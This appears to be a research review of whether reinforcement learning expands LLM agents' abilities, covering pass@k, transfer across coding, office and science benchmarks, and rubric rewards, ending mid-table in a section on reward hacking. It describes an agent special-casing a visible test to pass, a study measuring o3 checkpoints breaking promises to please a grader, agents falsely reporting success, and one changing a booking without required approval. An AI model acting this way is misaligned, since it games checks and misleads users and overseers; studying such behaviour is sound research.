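*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@k for an agent that searches a small set of documents. The most important test had 100 questions with two linked steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Before further training, it solved 77 questions at least once. GRPO on 200 questions raised this to 81, while supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 instead lowered it to 73.

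Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence for that is weak. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the original model never did, and failed one that the original had solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training left out, each model solved three that the other never did. Pass@1 on the linked questions fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. A question with no success in 64 attempts could also have a success rate of more than 4% per attempt. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the result as a shift in probability between strategies the model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues described. The evidence for an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger, since the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions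 that the fine-tuned model never did, while the reverse was true of only one.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, covers much longer searches of up to 200 steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on writing biomedical reports, the model's best result in two attempts was better than the untrained model's best in sixteen. In a related experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the untrained model had failed 16 times became solvable at least some of the time, although the developers had left them out of training. The untrained model would probably have solved some of these with more attempts, because a task with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of producing 16 failures in a row.

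Results for coding agents look better than those for mathematics, though they are based on few attempts. The table includes a run by Golubev and colleagues and another from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. Both combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Pass@1, untrained | Pass@1, trained | Attempts (*k*) | Pass@k, untrained | Pass@k, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
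| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 11% | 39% | 10 | 31% | 58% |
| *Teaching Agents*, 270 held-out Verified problems | 31.9% | 43.0% | 8 | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| *Teaching Agents*, SWE-Bench Pro | 2.3% | 20.2% | 8 | 7.4% | 22.8% |

The trained models kept most or all of their lead with more attempts. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, however, most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from the supervised stage, and the additional lead from reinforcement learning shrank from 4.5 points with one attempt to 3.2 with eight. Eight or ten attempts are too few to rule out that the trained models would lose their lead with more, since the curves in Yang's own training runs did not cross until about 200 attempts.

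*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, including on Terminal-Bench. But when the number of turns was tightly limited, their advantage shrank, vanished or reversed.

Like models that reason about mathematics, agents seem to gain little from reinforcement learning on tasks that are too hard for the starting model. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, the starting model never used the harder tools correctly, so a reward for the final result gave it nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues at Tencent saw a similar pattern in their terminal agent T1. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 58% to 78% on medium tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

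### Why hundreds of steps make pass@k hard to read

In a short problem, failing 256 times is fairly good evidence that a model can't solve it. In a long task, it may show only that the model makes too many small mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about one attempt in 28,500, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 0.2%. At 99% per step, it finishes 13% of attempts and its pass@64 is nearly 100%, though it has learned no kind of step that it couldn't do before. By the definition that Zhai and colleagues use, this isn't an expansion, because the weaker model would succeed eventually, although confirming that would take too many attempts to be practical.

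The compute required is a problem even with fewer attempts per task. Measuring pass@256 on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add new features to existing projects, would take almost 29,000 runs. At up to 256,000 tokens per run, that could use over seven billion tokens per model.

A limit on turns can also make an agent look less able than it is. *SWE-Master* reports that about 20% of attempts early in reinforcement learning ended because the agent ran out of turns or tokens, often while writing and rewriting its own tests. Of these unfinished attempts, 24.3% already contained a correct fix, but an ordinary pass@k would count them as failures because the agent never submitted it.

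An unfamiliar harness can hide a model's ability in the same way, as Codex did with Qwen3.5-4B. Weak tests, like some of SWE-Gym's, make a model look more capable than it is, because each extra attempt raises the chance that a wrong patch passes.

### One pass over 1,700 coding tasks

Mehta and colleagues tested whether training a model on one set of coding tasks improves its performance on others. They trained a LoRA adapter for Kimi K2.7 Code in one pass through 1,000 repository tasks and then 700 terminal tasks. They gave partial credit for unfinished work and used a harness much like mini-SWE-agent.

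| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | 439 to 474 of 731 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | 35 to 49 of 113 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 60 to 73 of 89 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1 of 74 to 8 of 66 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
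| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0 to 5 of 66 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1 to 5 of 20 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge AI collected its training tasks. SWE-Marathon is the furthest from the training data. Its tasks require building complete systems, such as a working copy of a software library, and allow up to ten hours each. Training did not use the Terminus 2 or Claude Code harnesses, so the two results in those harnesses also suggest that the gains carry over to new harnesses.

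Half of the intervals include zero, but when the benchmarks are pooled, the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The pooled test counts Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark because version 4 is a revision of version 3. The pooled gain is 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, which is a safer estimate than the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon.

Each evaluation of the trained model is a single run. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the leaderboard. That 4.5-point difference is about as large as the trained model's whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's runs failed because of problems with the harness and were not scored. Counting them as failures would lower its score to 10.8%.

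Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks work. The experiment didn't compare them with cheaper tasks under the same training, so it can't show that the experts' work was worth the money.

### What the failed attempts looked like

The analysis of individual runs is the most direct evidence on whether the model gained new abilities. In the company's own test on DeepSWE, the untrained model failed 83 tasks. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed runs broke nothing that had worked before. The model usually built most of the feature and missed one or two requirements.

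Mehta and colleagues then compared runs on tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterwards. They describe four kinds of careless finishing. The untrained model sometimes dropped a requirement partway through. In a task with 20 requirements for a web framework, it wrote two functions correctly but didn't attach them to the object named in the instructions. It also tested too narrowly. In one task it had to support default values in both named and unnamed functions, but it tested only unnamed functions, the only kind its code could handle.

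A third kind of failure was breaking something that should have stayed the same. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the model deleted two visible components and decided in its final review that this was harmless. The fourth was checking work against a false assumption. The model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and created its reference data under the same assumption, so its check couldn't reveal the mistake. After training, it picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that should produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. In another task, it had no reference program for testing its decompressor, so it wrote a compressor first.

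The trained model's median number of steps also fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the gain didn't come simply from working longer.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the knowledge it needed. The near-misses support this. The four kinds of failure are weaker evidence, because the comparison covers only tasks where training helped. The trained model may make the same mistakes on tasks it still fails, or on tasks that only the untrained model solved. Counting each kind of mistake in a random sample of runs from both models, without knowing which model produced which run, would show how much less often the trained model makes them.

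### Transfer from one coding task to another

Fixing reported issues is the most common kind of training task, but *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 70% of real requests to coding agents were for something else. The paper reports that agents trained only to fix issues don't reliably get better at writing tests or building a library.

To find out why, they sorted the actions in successful runs into reasoning, exploring the repository, running existing code, writing the solution and checking it. The mix was similar for fixing issues, writing tests and building libraries, so training on one of these tasks should in principle help a lot with the others. But a model fine-tuned on SWE-Gym's issues still explored and reasoned too little and often failed to edit files. It had learned to fix more issues without becoming good at the skills the three tasks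 share.

Xie and colleagues therefore designed four simpler tasks around those skills. The agent has to find a function from its description, find the code responsible for an issue, mark everything a function calls, or rewrite a function's missing body. None of them requires getting the full project to run, so two containers were enough for 4,470 examples from 762 repositories. After supervised fine-tuning on these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a test-writing benchmark and 5.1 on a library-building benchmark, although the fine-tuning included none of the tasks in those benchmarks.

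The model trained on the new tasks reached 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for the version trained on SWE-Gym's issues. That comparison favours the new tasks, because SWE-Gym supplied only 491 examples, from older teacher models. The tasks that failed to transfer are more informative. Training helped little when the task was to plan a fix without editing any file, write a short program in an empty repository, or replace text at a location given in the instructions. A useful exercise apparently has to combine searching, deciding and editing.

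The gain on building libraries may be small because agents explore differently when they build libraries than when they fix issues. When they fix issues, about 35% of their exploration commands search for text inside files. When they build libraries, only about 5% do, and most of the rest list folders or look for files by name.

Other work found broader gains. In *CodeMidas* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks derived from existing source code raised scores on five outside benchmarks, including DeepSWE (from 10.0% to 21.7%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 63.7% to 72.2%). *ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for terminal work, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 13.2 points. Gains seem to carry over between coding tasks, but less reliably when all the training tasks are of one kind.

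### Is finishing the work a new ability?

Most of the direct evidence favours better use of existing abilities. The untrained Kimi model could write the two functions it put in the wrong place. *SWE-Master*'s agent often had a correct fix that it didn't submit. In the SPROUT experiments, a diagnosis of the failed tests helped GPT-5.6 Luna double its DeepSWE score without training. In *KARL*, the untrained model kept searching after it had the evidence it needed. On 87 questions where both the trained and the untrained model found every necessary document, training cut the average number of searches from 91 to 32 and raised accuracy from 53% to 71%.

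The argument that post-training adds a new ability is that noticing unfinished work is itself a skill. An agent has to find its own mistakes because nobody gives it the hidden tests, so a model that can only fix faults someone else points out can't be left to finish a task alone. The experiments on combining skills also suggest that reinforcement learning can join known steps into a procedure that the starting model almost never produces. Writing a compressor to test a decompressor might be an example, but no one has checked how often the starting model would do this.

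The results on Terminal-Bench 4 don't show whether training added new abilities or improved the use of existing ones, either. The untrained model solved none of the 66 tasks, but it had only one attempt at each. If it had a 10% chance of solving each of the five tasks that the trained model solved, it would have had a 59% chance of failing all five.

Leading models still have room both to gain new abilities and to make better use of existing ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 long tasks in which an agent must keep building on its own code. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, so a large part of its weakness is unreliability. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model.

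Two measurements would help show whether training added new abilities or improved the use of existing ones. The one that needs less compute is to take the model from before agent training and run it a hundred times on each task that only the trained model solved, to see whether it ever solves them. It should have the same harness and a generous limit on turns. Five tasks would need only 500 runs. The other is to tell the earlier model to list every requirement, test each one and run the existing tests before it submits. If that instruction produced most of the gain, the model could already do these things when asked, and training only made them automatic.

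The third test would give both models the same almost-finished repository and score separately whether each model finds the missing requirement and whether it can implement that requirement once someone has named it. If both models implemented named requirements equally well but the trained one found many more missing ones by itself, training would have taught it to notice omissions without much changing its programming skill.

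## Transfer beyond coding

The fourth test is whether a model that has learned to look for missing requirements in a repository also does so with a budget or a contract. This is a separate question from whether skills learned in office work transfer to coding, for which the evidence here is more direct.

### From coding to other work

Most office work now happens in software, and an agent that can write and run scripts can use a business program without anyone first building tools for it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) cites two earlier findings that support this idea. In one, adding code to the pretraining data improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. In the other, an agent that acted by running Python had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that acted through text or JSON. Neither finding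 shows what post-training on code does, because the first is about pretraining and the second is about the format of actions.

Ivanov and colleagues at the company Agentic Labs then gave business tasks to a coding agent. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. The agent had a shell, the database login details and examples of five kinds of record. In one task, a customer wants 40 office chairs within 7 days for $12,000 and another wants 30 within 10 days for $9,000. The agent has to decide which chairs to take from stock and which to manufacture. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25% without changing the list price. A program then checks the database to see whether the agent met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records correctly and followed the company's rules.

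Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the ten easy tasks. Scores for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 fell sharply on tasks with five or more decisions and five or more constraints, although many of those tasks would also be hard for a person without a computer.

Some of the agent's failures had little to do with programming skill, and it nearly always reported success. When the rules allowed only American suppliers, it wrote code that searched supplier names for words such as "American" or "Northern", though the database had a country field. In another task, it had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed they must be in a fridge, searched for one that didn't exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. In a third, it split up an employee's holiday although the rules required consecutive days.

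Ivanov and colleagues suggest that coding training may encourage this overconfidence. Faulty code usually produces an error message, but a bad business decision in Odoo doesn't, so a model that has practised mostly on code may have learned to treat a script that runs as a finished job. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a model without coding training, which might have been just as overconfident. Coding skill wasn't always enough even for the technical part. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Sonnet 4.5's or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo. Fuller documentation might have prevented some of those mistakes.

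The study therefore shows where two finished 2025-era models failed, but not which abilities they gained or lost through coding training. A direct test would compare the same model just before and just after its coding training on identical web research, customer service and office tasks. The Kimi model that Surge AI trained on 1,700 coding tasks would be a good candidate, since its published results cover only software and terminal work.

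### From office work to coding

Surge AI has run the opposite test. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and files. None was a software-engineering task. For example, the agent might have to combine contracts, spending records, usage data and notice periods to recommend which of a company's software subscriptions to cancel. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 turns.

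The untrained model rarely completed such tasks, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. It then used GSPO with eight rollouts per task. A program checked the files and records at the end of each rollout, and the reward depended mainly on the share of criteria satisfied. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), gives results for the same model on a wider set of benchmarks.

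| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reserved tasks | Office work, as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Choosing and calling functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
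| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of 731 problems. Treating the two runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10 points, so the gain is probably not due to chance in the test, though a second training run might give a different result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks. Toolathlon is a less independent test than the others because the training tasks reused some of its tools and the team looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing the model and its teacher.

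Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to four behaviours. The trained model was better at choosing the right immediate goal, gathering and keeping the information it needed, holding on to the original requirements while fixing one part of the work, and checking the result. For each behaviour, they give paired examples from office work and software.

In one office task, the agent had to calculate how often homepage clicks led to store visits. The trained model divided visits by clicks, while the untrained model divided clicks by visits and carried on even after noting that the resulting rates above 100% were strange. In a software task, both models found existing functions that did most of what the issue required. The trained model reused them, but the untrained model wrote its own version and changed behaviour it should have kept.

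The examples of losing sight of a requirement are also closely alike. When planning a student's courses, the untrained model correctly rejected a first-year course because the task allowed only second-year ones, but added it later while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, the untrained model first wrote a text parser correctly, then changed the parser back to satisfy an old test that expected the previous behaviour.

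These cases come only from tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained one solved, so they can't show how common each mistake was. The paper lists 12 newly solved tasks among the 40 reserved ones, but a score of 27.5% is only 11 tasks, so some pairs probably come from other runs. The measurements over all 731 repair problems are stronger evidence that the model's working habits changed. The share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the share of retrieved material that the model had already read fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

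What caused the change is less certain. Ritchie and colleagues say that their explanation, practice on long tasks with many connected parts, remains a hypothesis. At least four other things may have contributed:

- The model learned from Kimi K2.6 before reinforcement learning began. It may have copied that model's habit of testing its work, and the experiment has no result for the supervised stage alone.
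- Some of the office tasks used terminals and shell commands. The training had no software engineering in it, but it did include practice with tools that a software agent uses constantly.
- The reward encouraged effort directly, through a minimum score for weak attempts.
- The starting score was low. Cui and colleagues measured 30.8% on SWE-Bench Pro for an untrained model with 9 billion parameters, against 20.5% for this model with 122 billion. The setups differed, but the larger model may have been working well below its ability, and training may partly have corrected that.

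The minimum score applied to attempts that satisfied fewer than half of the criteria, and Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues give its formula, which simplifies to

$$e = 0.05\min(n,6) + 0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{normal finish}] + 0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{more than 3 tools}]$$

where *n* is the number of tool calls. An attempt that made six calls to two tools, finished normally and satisfied one criterion in ten would get 0.35 instead of 0.10. This could explain why the model more often tried a task and brought it to an end. It doesn't directly explain why the model ran more tests or wrote smaller patches, because the reward contained nothing about either.

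The result is also weaker evidence for the value of office tasks as training data than for transfer itself. Surge AI sells training data, and it didn't compare these tasks with the same amount of software training, which might have raised the repair score much more. The model got worse during a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, which suggests that further progress would need more varied tasks.

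### When practice in one setting harms another

Narrow training can have the opposite effect. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one simulated setting at a time and tested it in three others. The settings were WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a simulated household; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The table shows the runs that began after supervised fine-tuning. The last column is the average change in the three settings not used for training, calculated from the published scores.

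| Training setting | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt | Gain in training setting, in points | Average change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | −2.2 |

Scores fell in all twelve combinations of training and test setting. Liu, Guan and colleagues therefore asked which training settings did the least damage. They found that realism mattered little, since training on an abstract puzzle did less harm than training in a simulated household. Two other properties predicted the outcome better: how much information the agent had to read at each step, measured by observation length, and how much planning the task needed, measured by the length of attempts, with every failure counted as 50 steps.

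Four settings are too few to establish such a pattern. Three of them also have almost the same attempt length, so the evidence about planning comes largely from WebShop. The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that the more a model learns in one setting, the more it forgets elsewhere. The researchers tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points. The model still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop versions in other settings, so forgetting doesn't depend only on how much a model has learned.

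One experiment tested the effect of information by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of the training attempts, such as a monitor in the simulated house that displayed a shopping page. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. For the WebShop version, this reduced the average loss elsewhere from 4.7 points to 0.3. The benefit was smaller for the ALFWorld version (6.7 points to 5.5) and the Sokoban version (3.7 to 2.5).

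Adding distracting text clearly helped, but perhaps not for the stated reason. WebShop gained the most from the extra text, even though its observations were already among the longest. The distractions may have taught the model to pick out what mattered instead of relying on the fixed layout of one shop. Bai and colleagues' meaningless tool names may have worked in a similar way.

Two training choices also affected how much of its performance in other settings the model kept. Letting it reason step by step during reinforcement learning preserved that performance, even where it didn't raise the score in the training setting. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced the losses in settings its examples covered but worsened results in the others. After training in WebShop, the model's success rate in ALFWorld, which the examples covered, fell by 22% of its starting value, compared with 58% without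 the fine-tuning. In Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, it fell by 36%, whereas without the fine-tuning it rose slightly.

These losses and Surge AI's gains are compatible. The Surge model was about fifteen times as large and was trained on 27 categories of task instead of one. Its test benchmarks also resembled its training more closely, because nearly all of them involve reading files or records and calling tools, whereas a box-pushing puzzle has little in common with shopping. The Meta study suggests that training a model on code can make its other skills worse without the developer noticing. Large developers can guard against this by mixing many kinds of task, but then an outsider can't tell which skills transferred from coding and which came from direct training.

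### Rewards for work without a test suite

A developer can train a model directly on professional work instead of relying on transfer from coding. The obstacle is grading that work, because a program can check whether a function returns the right value but not whether a memo gives a board sound advice.

The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria specific to one task. After each rollout, a second model reads the finished document and marks each criterion as met or unmet. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of available points the document earns, which GRPO or a similar algorithm can use just as it uses test results. Unlike the reward models of preference training, the second model makes narrow judgments that an expert could check.

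Good grading criteria are hard to write for much the same reason as good software tests: they can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a task in which an agent prepares a forecast update for a company's board. The board can approve the forecast immediately, but lawyers must still clear the wording for outsiders. A criterion that required a particular phrase from the reference answer would reject other good answers. One that required only a useful update would accept an answer that left out the legal clearance. Paper Instruments' criterion requires the document to separate what the board can approve now from what still needs clearance, in any wording.

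Paper Instruments decided not to use records of real customers' requests because they are too ambiguous. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric based on that person's preference would penalise an agent that ranked them by market value, which is equally reasonable. Tasks written by experts avoid the ambiguity but cost more, so the company generated its tasks automatically.

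The company reports that training raised the open model GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 4.1 points on six benchmarks of knowledge work, while the model generated 6.5% fewer tokens. On tests the company designed, the trained model came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. All these figures come from the company, which is promoting the model. The average gain is also modest compared with many of the gains from coding practice.

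Mercor, a company that sells tasks written by professionals, reports a larger gain and has published much more of its method. Its benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each is set in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, plus email and chat. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,928 other tasks of the same kind, with no supervised stage first. Pass@1 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of about 54 tasks. The company released the training script, trained weights and evaluation records, so others can check much of this, although the training tasks are for sale.

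Before training, Mercor looked for failures caused by the harness. The PowerPoint tool returned an empty result even when it had worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some Python packages were missing. Fixing these and similar problems raised the average reward of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one pass of training in the faulty harness would have raised it by about as much. Anyone who had trained first would probably have taught the model to work around faults such as the broken PDF reader and mistaken the gain for professional skill.

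Mercor also had to repair its grading. Tasks graded on the files an agent had changed were much harder to learn than tasks graded on its final answer, because of the program that extracted the changes. Once Mercor replaced that program, the model could learn those tasks. A poor grader can therefore make a skill look unlearnable, much as overly strict tests made some of SWE-Gym's tasks look hard.

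Mercor also tested the trained models in OpenCode, which offered only a shell and file tools, whereas the training harness had special tools for documents and email. The company says most of the improvement carried over, and that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose as well. This is a second report of transfer from office work to command-line work, but it has the same complication as Surge AI's. The smaller model transferred better, and it had come to do more and more of its office work by running code, so it had in effect been practising part of the skill that Terminal-Bench measures.

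Some office work can be graded without a rubric because the agent leaves records that a program can check. Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses this approach for customer service, with a simulated customer who answers the agent's questions. In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

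Across 507 tasks, the number that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass all 20 attempts only 12% of the time, and it would need a chance of almost 97% to do so half the time. The increase could therefore come from small improvements on tasks the model already usually passed. That would be better use of an existing ability under the second test, but in customer service the gain in reliability could determine whether a company can use the agent at all. Microsoft's figures come from its own benchmark and training run.

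Ivanov and colleagues complained that business software accepts bad decisions without an error message. ThinkingBox supplies that feedback during training, at least for rules that someone has written down and a program can check against the records. It can't check the quality of a merger memo this way. Rubrics cover more kinds of tasks, but they depend on a model's judgement, which an agent may learn to exploit.

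### Scientific work

Scientific tasks show how far coding skill alone could take the leading models in mid-2026, and how quickly that changed. In August, researchers at Stanford University and the team behind Terminal-Bench released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work. In one, an agent must use a season of satellite images to classify lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers rejected any that leading models could already solve easily.

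Claude Opus 5 scored highest at launch, with 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 22.4%, although both had solved more than 96% of SWE-bench Verified. Several models had also run on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a general set of difficult terminal tasks, in the same harnesses.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 21.4% |
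| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Every model scored 11 to 12 points lower on science than on general terminal work, and the models ranked in the same order on both. Skill at general terminal work therefore seems to have helped with science but not to have been enough for it. The size of the gap is weaker evidence than the ranking, because the organisers chose both sets of tasks to be hard and may have been stricter with one than the other.

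The gap did not last. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%, according to *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a results page by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark with grants. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Adding this to the October figure gives about 77%, more than double the best score of three months earlier.

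Progress was uneven across the sciences. GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of the tasks in mathematics and 79% in Earth science, but about 59% in the life sciences and in the physical sciences. Some of these groups are small, with only eight tasks in Earth science. Lee's broader comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by the research group Epoch AI, also found the model strong in mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's combined scale for software engineering (167 to 164), but it solved only 40% of Terminal-Bench-Science, far behind GPT-6 Astra. That gap would be surprising if scientific skill came mainly from practice with code.

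These scores can't show what the newer models learned or from which tasks, because several changes in training would produce the same rise on the leaderboard. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained the models directly on scientific work, improved their pretraining, or found that longer training on code and mathematics eventually carried over to science.

Professional work is still harder for agents, at least on some tests. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets for 101 tasks written by experts. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 15.8%, when it worked in Codex, but scored 7.9% in ChatGPT. The difference is only about eight tasks, but it suggests that a harness built for programming can help a model with financial work, even where training on code hasn't made the model good at that work.

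## Unwanted behaviour learned from rewards

Unwanted behaviour learned in one setting can carry over to others, just as skills can. In several experiments, models that learned a trick for passing one kind of test also changed in other ways, including in whether they kept their promises. This suggests that rewards shape general dispositions as well as skill with tools, though most of the evidence comes from unfinished or deliberately altered models.

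### A special case for a visible test

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a function that calculates postage. The agent can read a test in the repository, which checks that the function returns a price of 7.50 for a 3-kilogram parcel. The agent can't find the fault, so it adds a line that returns 7.50 whenever the weight is exactly 3. The test now passes, but the function still returns the wrong price for a 4-kilogram parcel. If the grader runs only that test, this reward hack earns the full reward.

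GRPO then reinforces it. If seven attempts at a real solution fail and only this one passes, it gets a large positive advantage, and training also reinforces any reasoning in which the model worked out what the test would check. The line about 3-kilogram parcels is useless in any other project, but the habit of finding the test and working backwards from it could earn reward wherever the grader is imperfect.

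*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles for points was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considered writing a special case, but solved the task properly because it decided the grader would probably catch the special case, would be reward-seeking without reward hacking. Its good behaviour would depend on its belief that something is checking.

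### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that is trying to help them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers describing what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They chose this over the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test and chosen the answer that looked best.

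Each measurement needs two copies of a model. One copy learns, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is how often the model's code has feature *f*, here list comprehensions. In the first term the grader, *G*, rewards *f* and the other party, *D*, prefers the alternative, and in the second term they swap. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed the opposing party because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing.

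They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Each version needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

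Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing the task | Difference in points |
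|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 24% | 40% | 16 |
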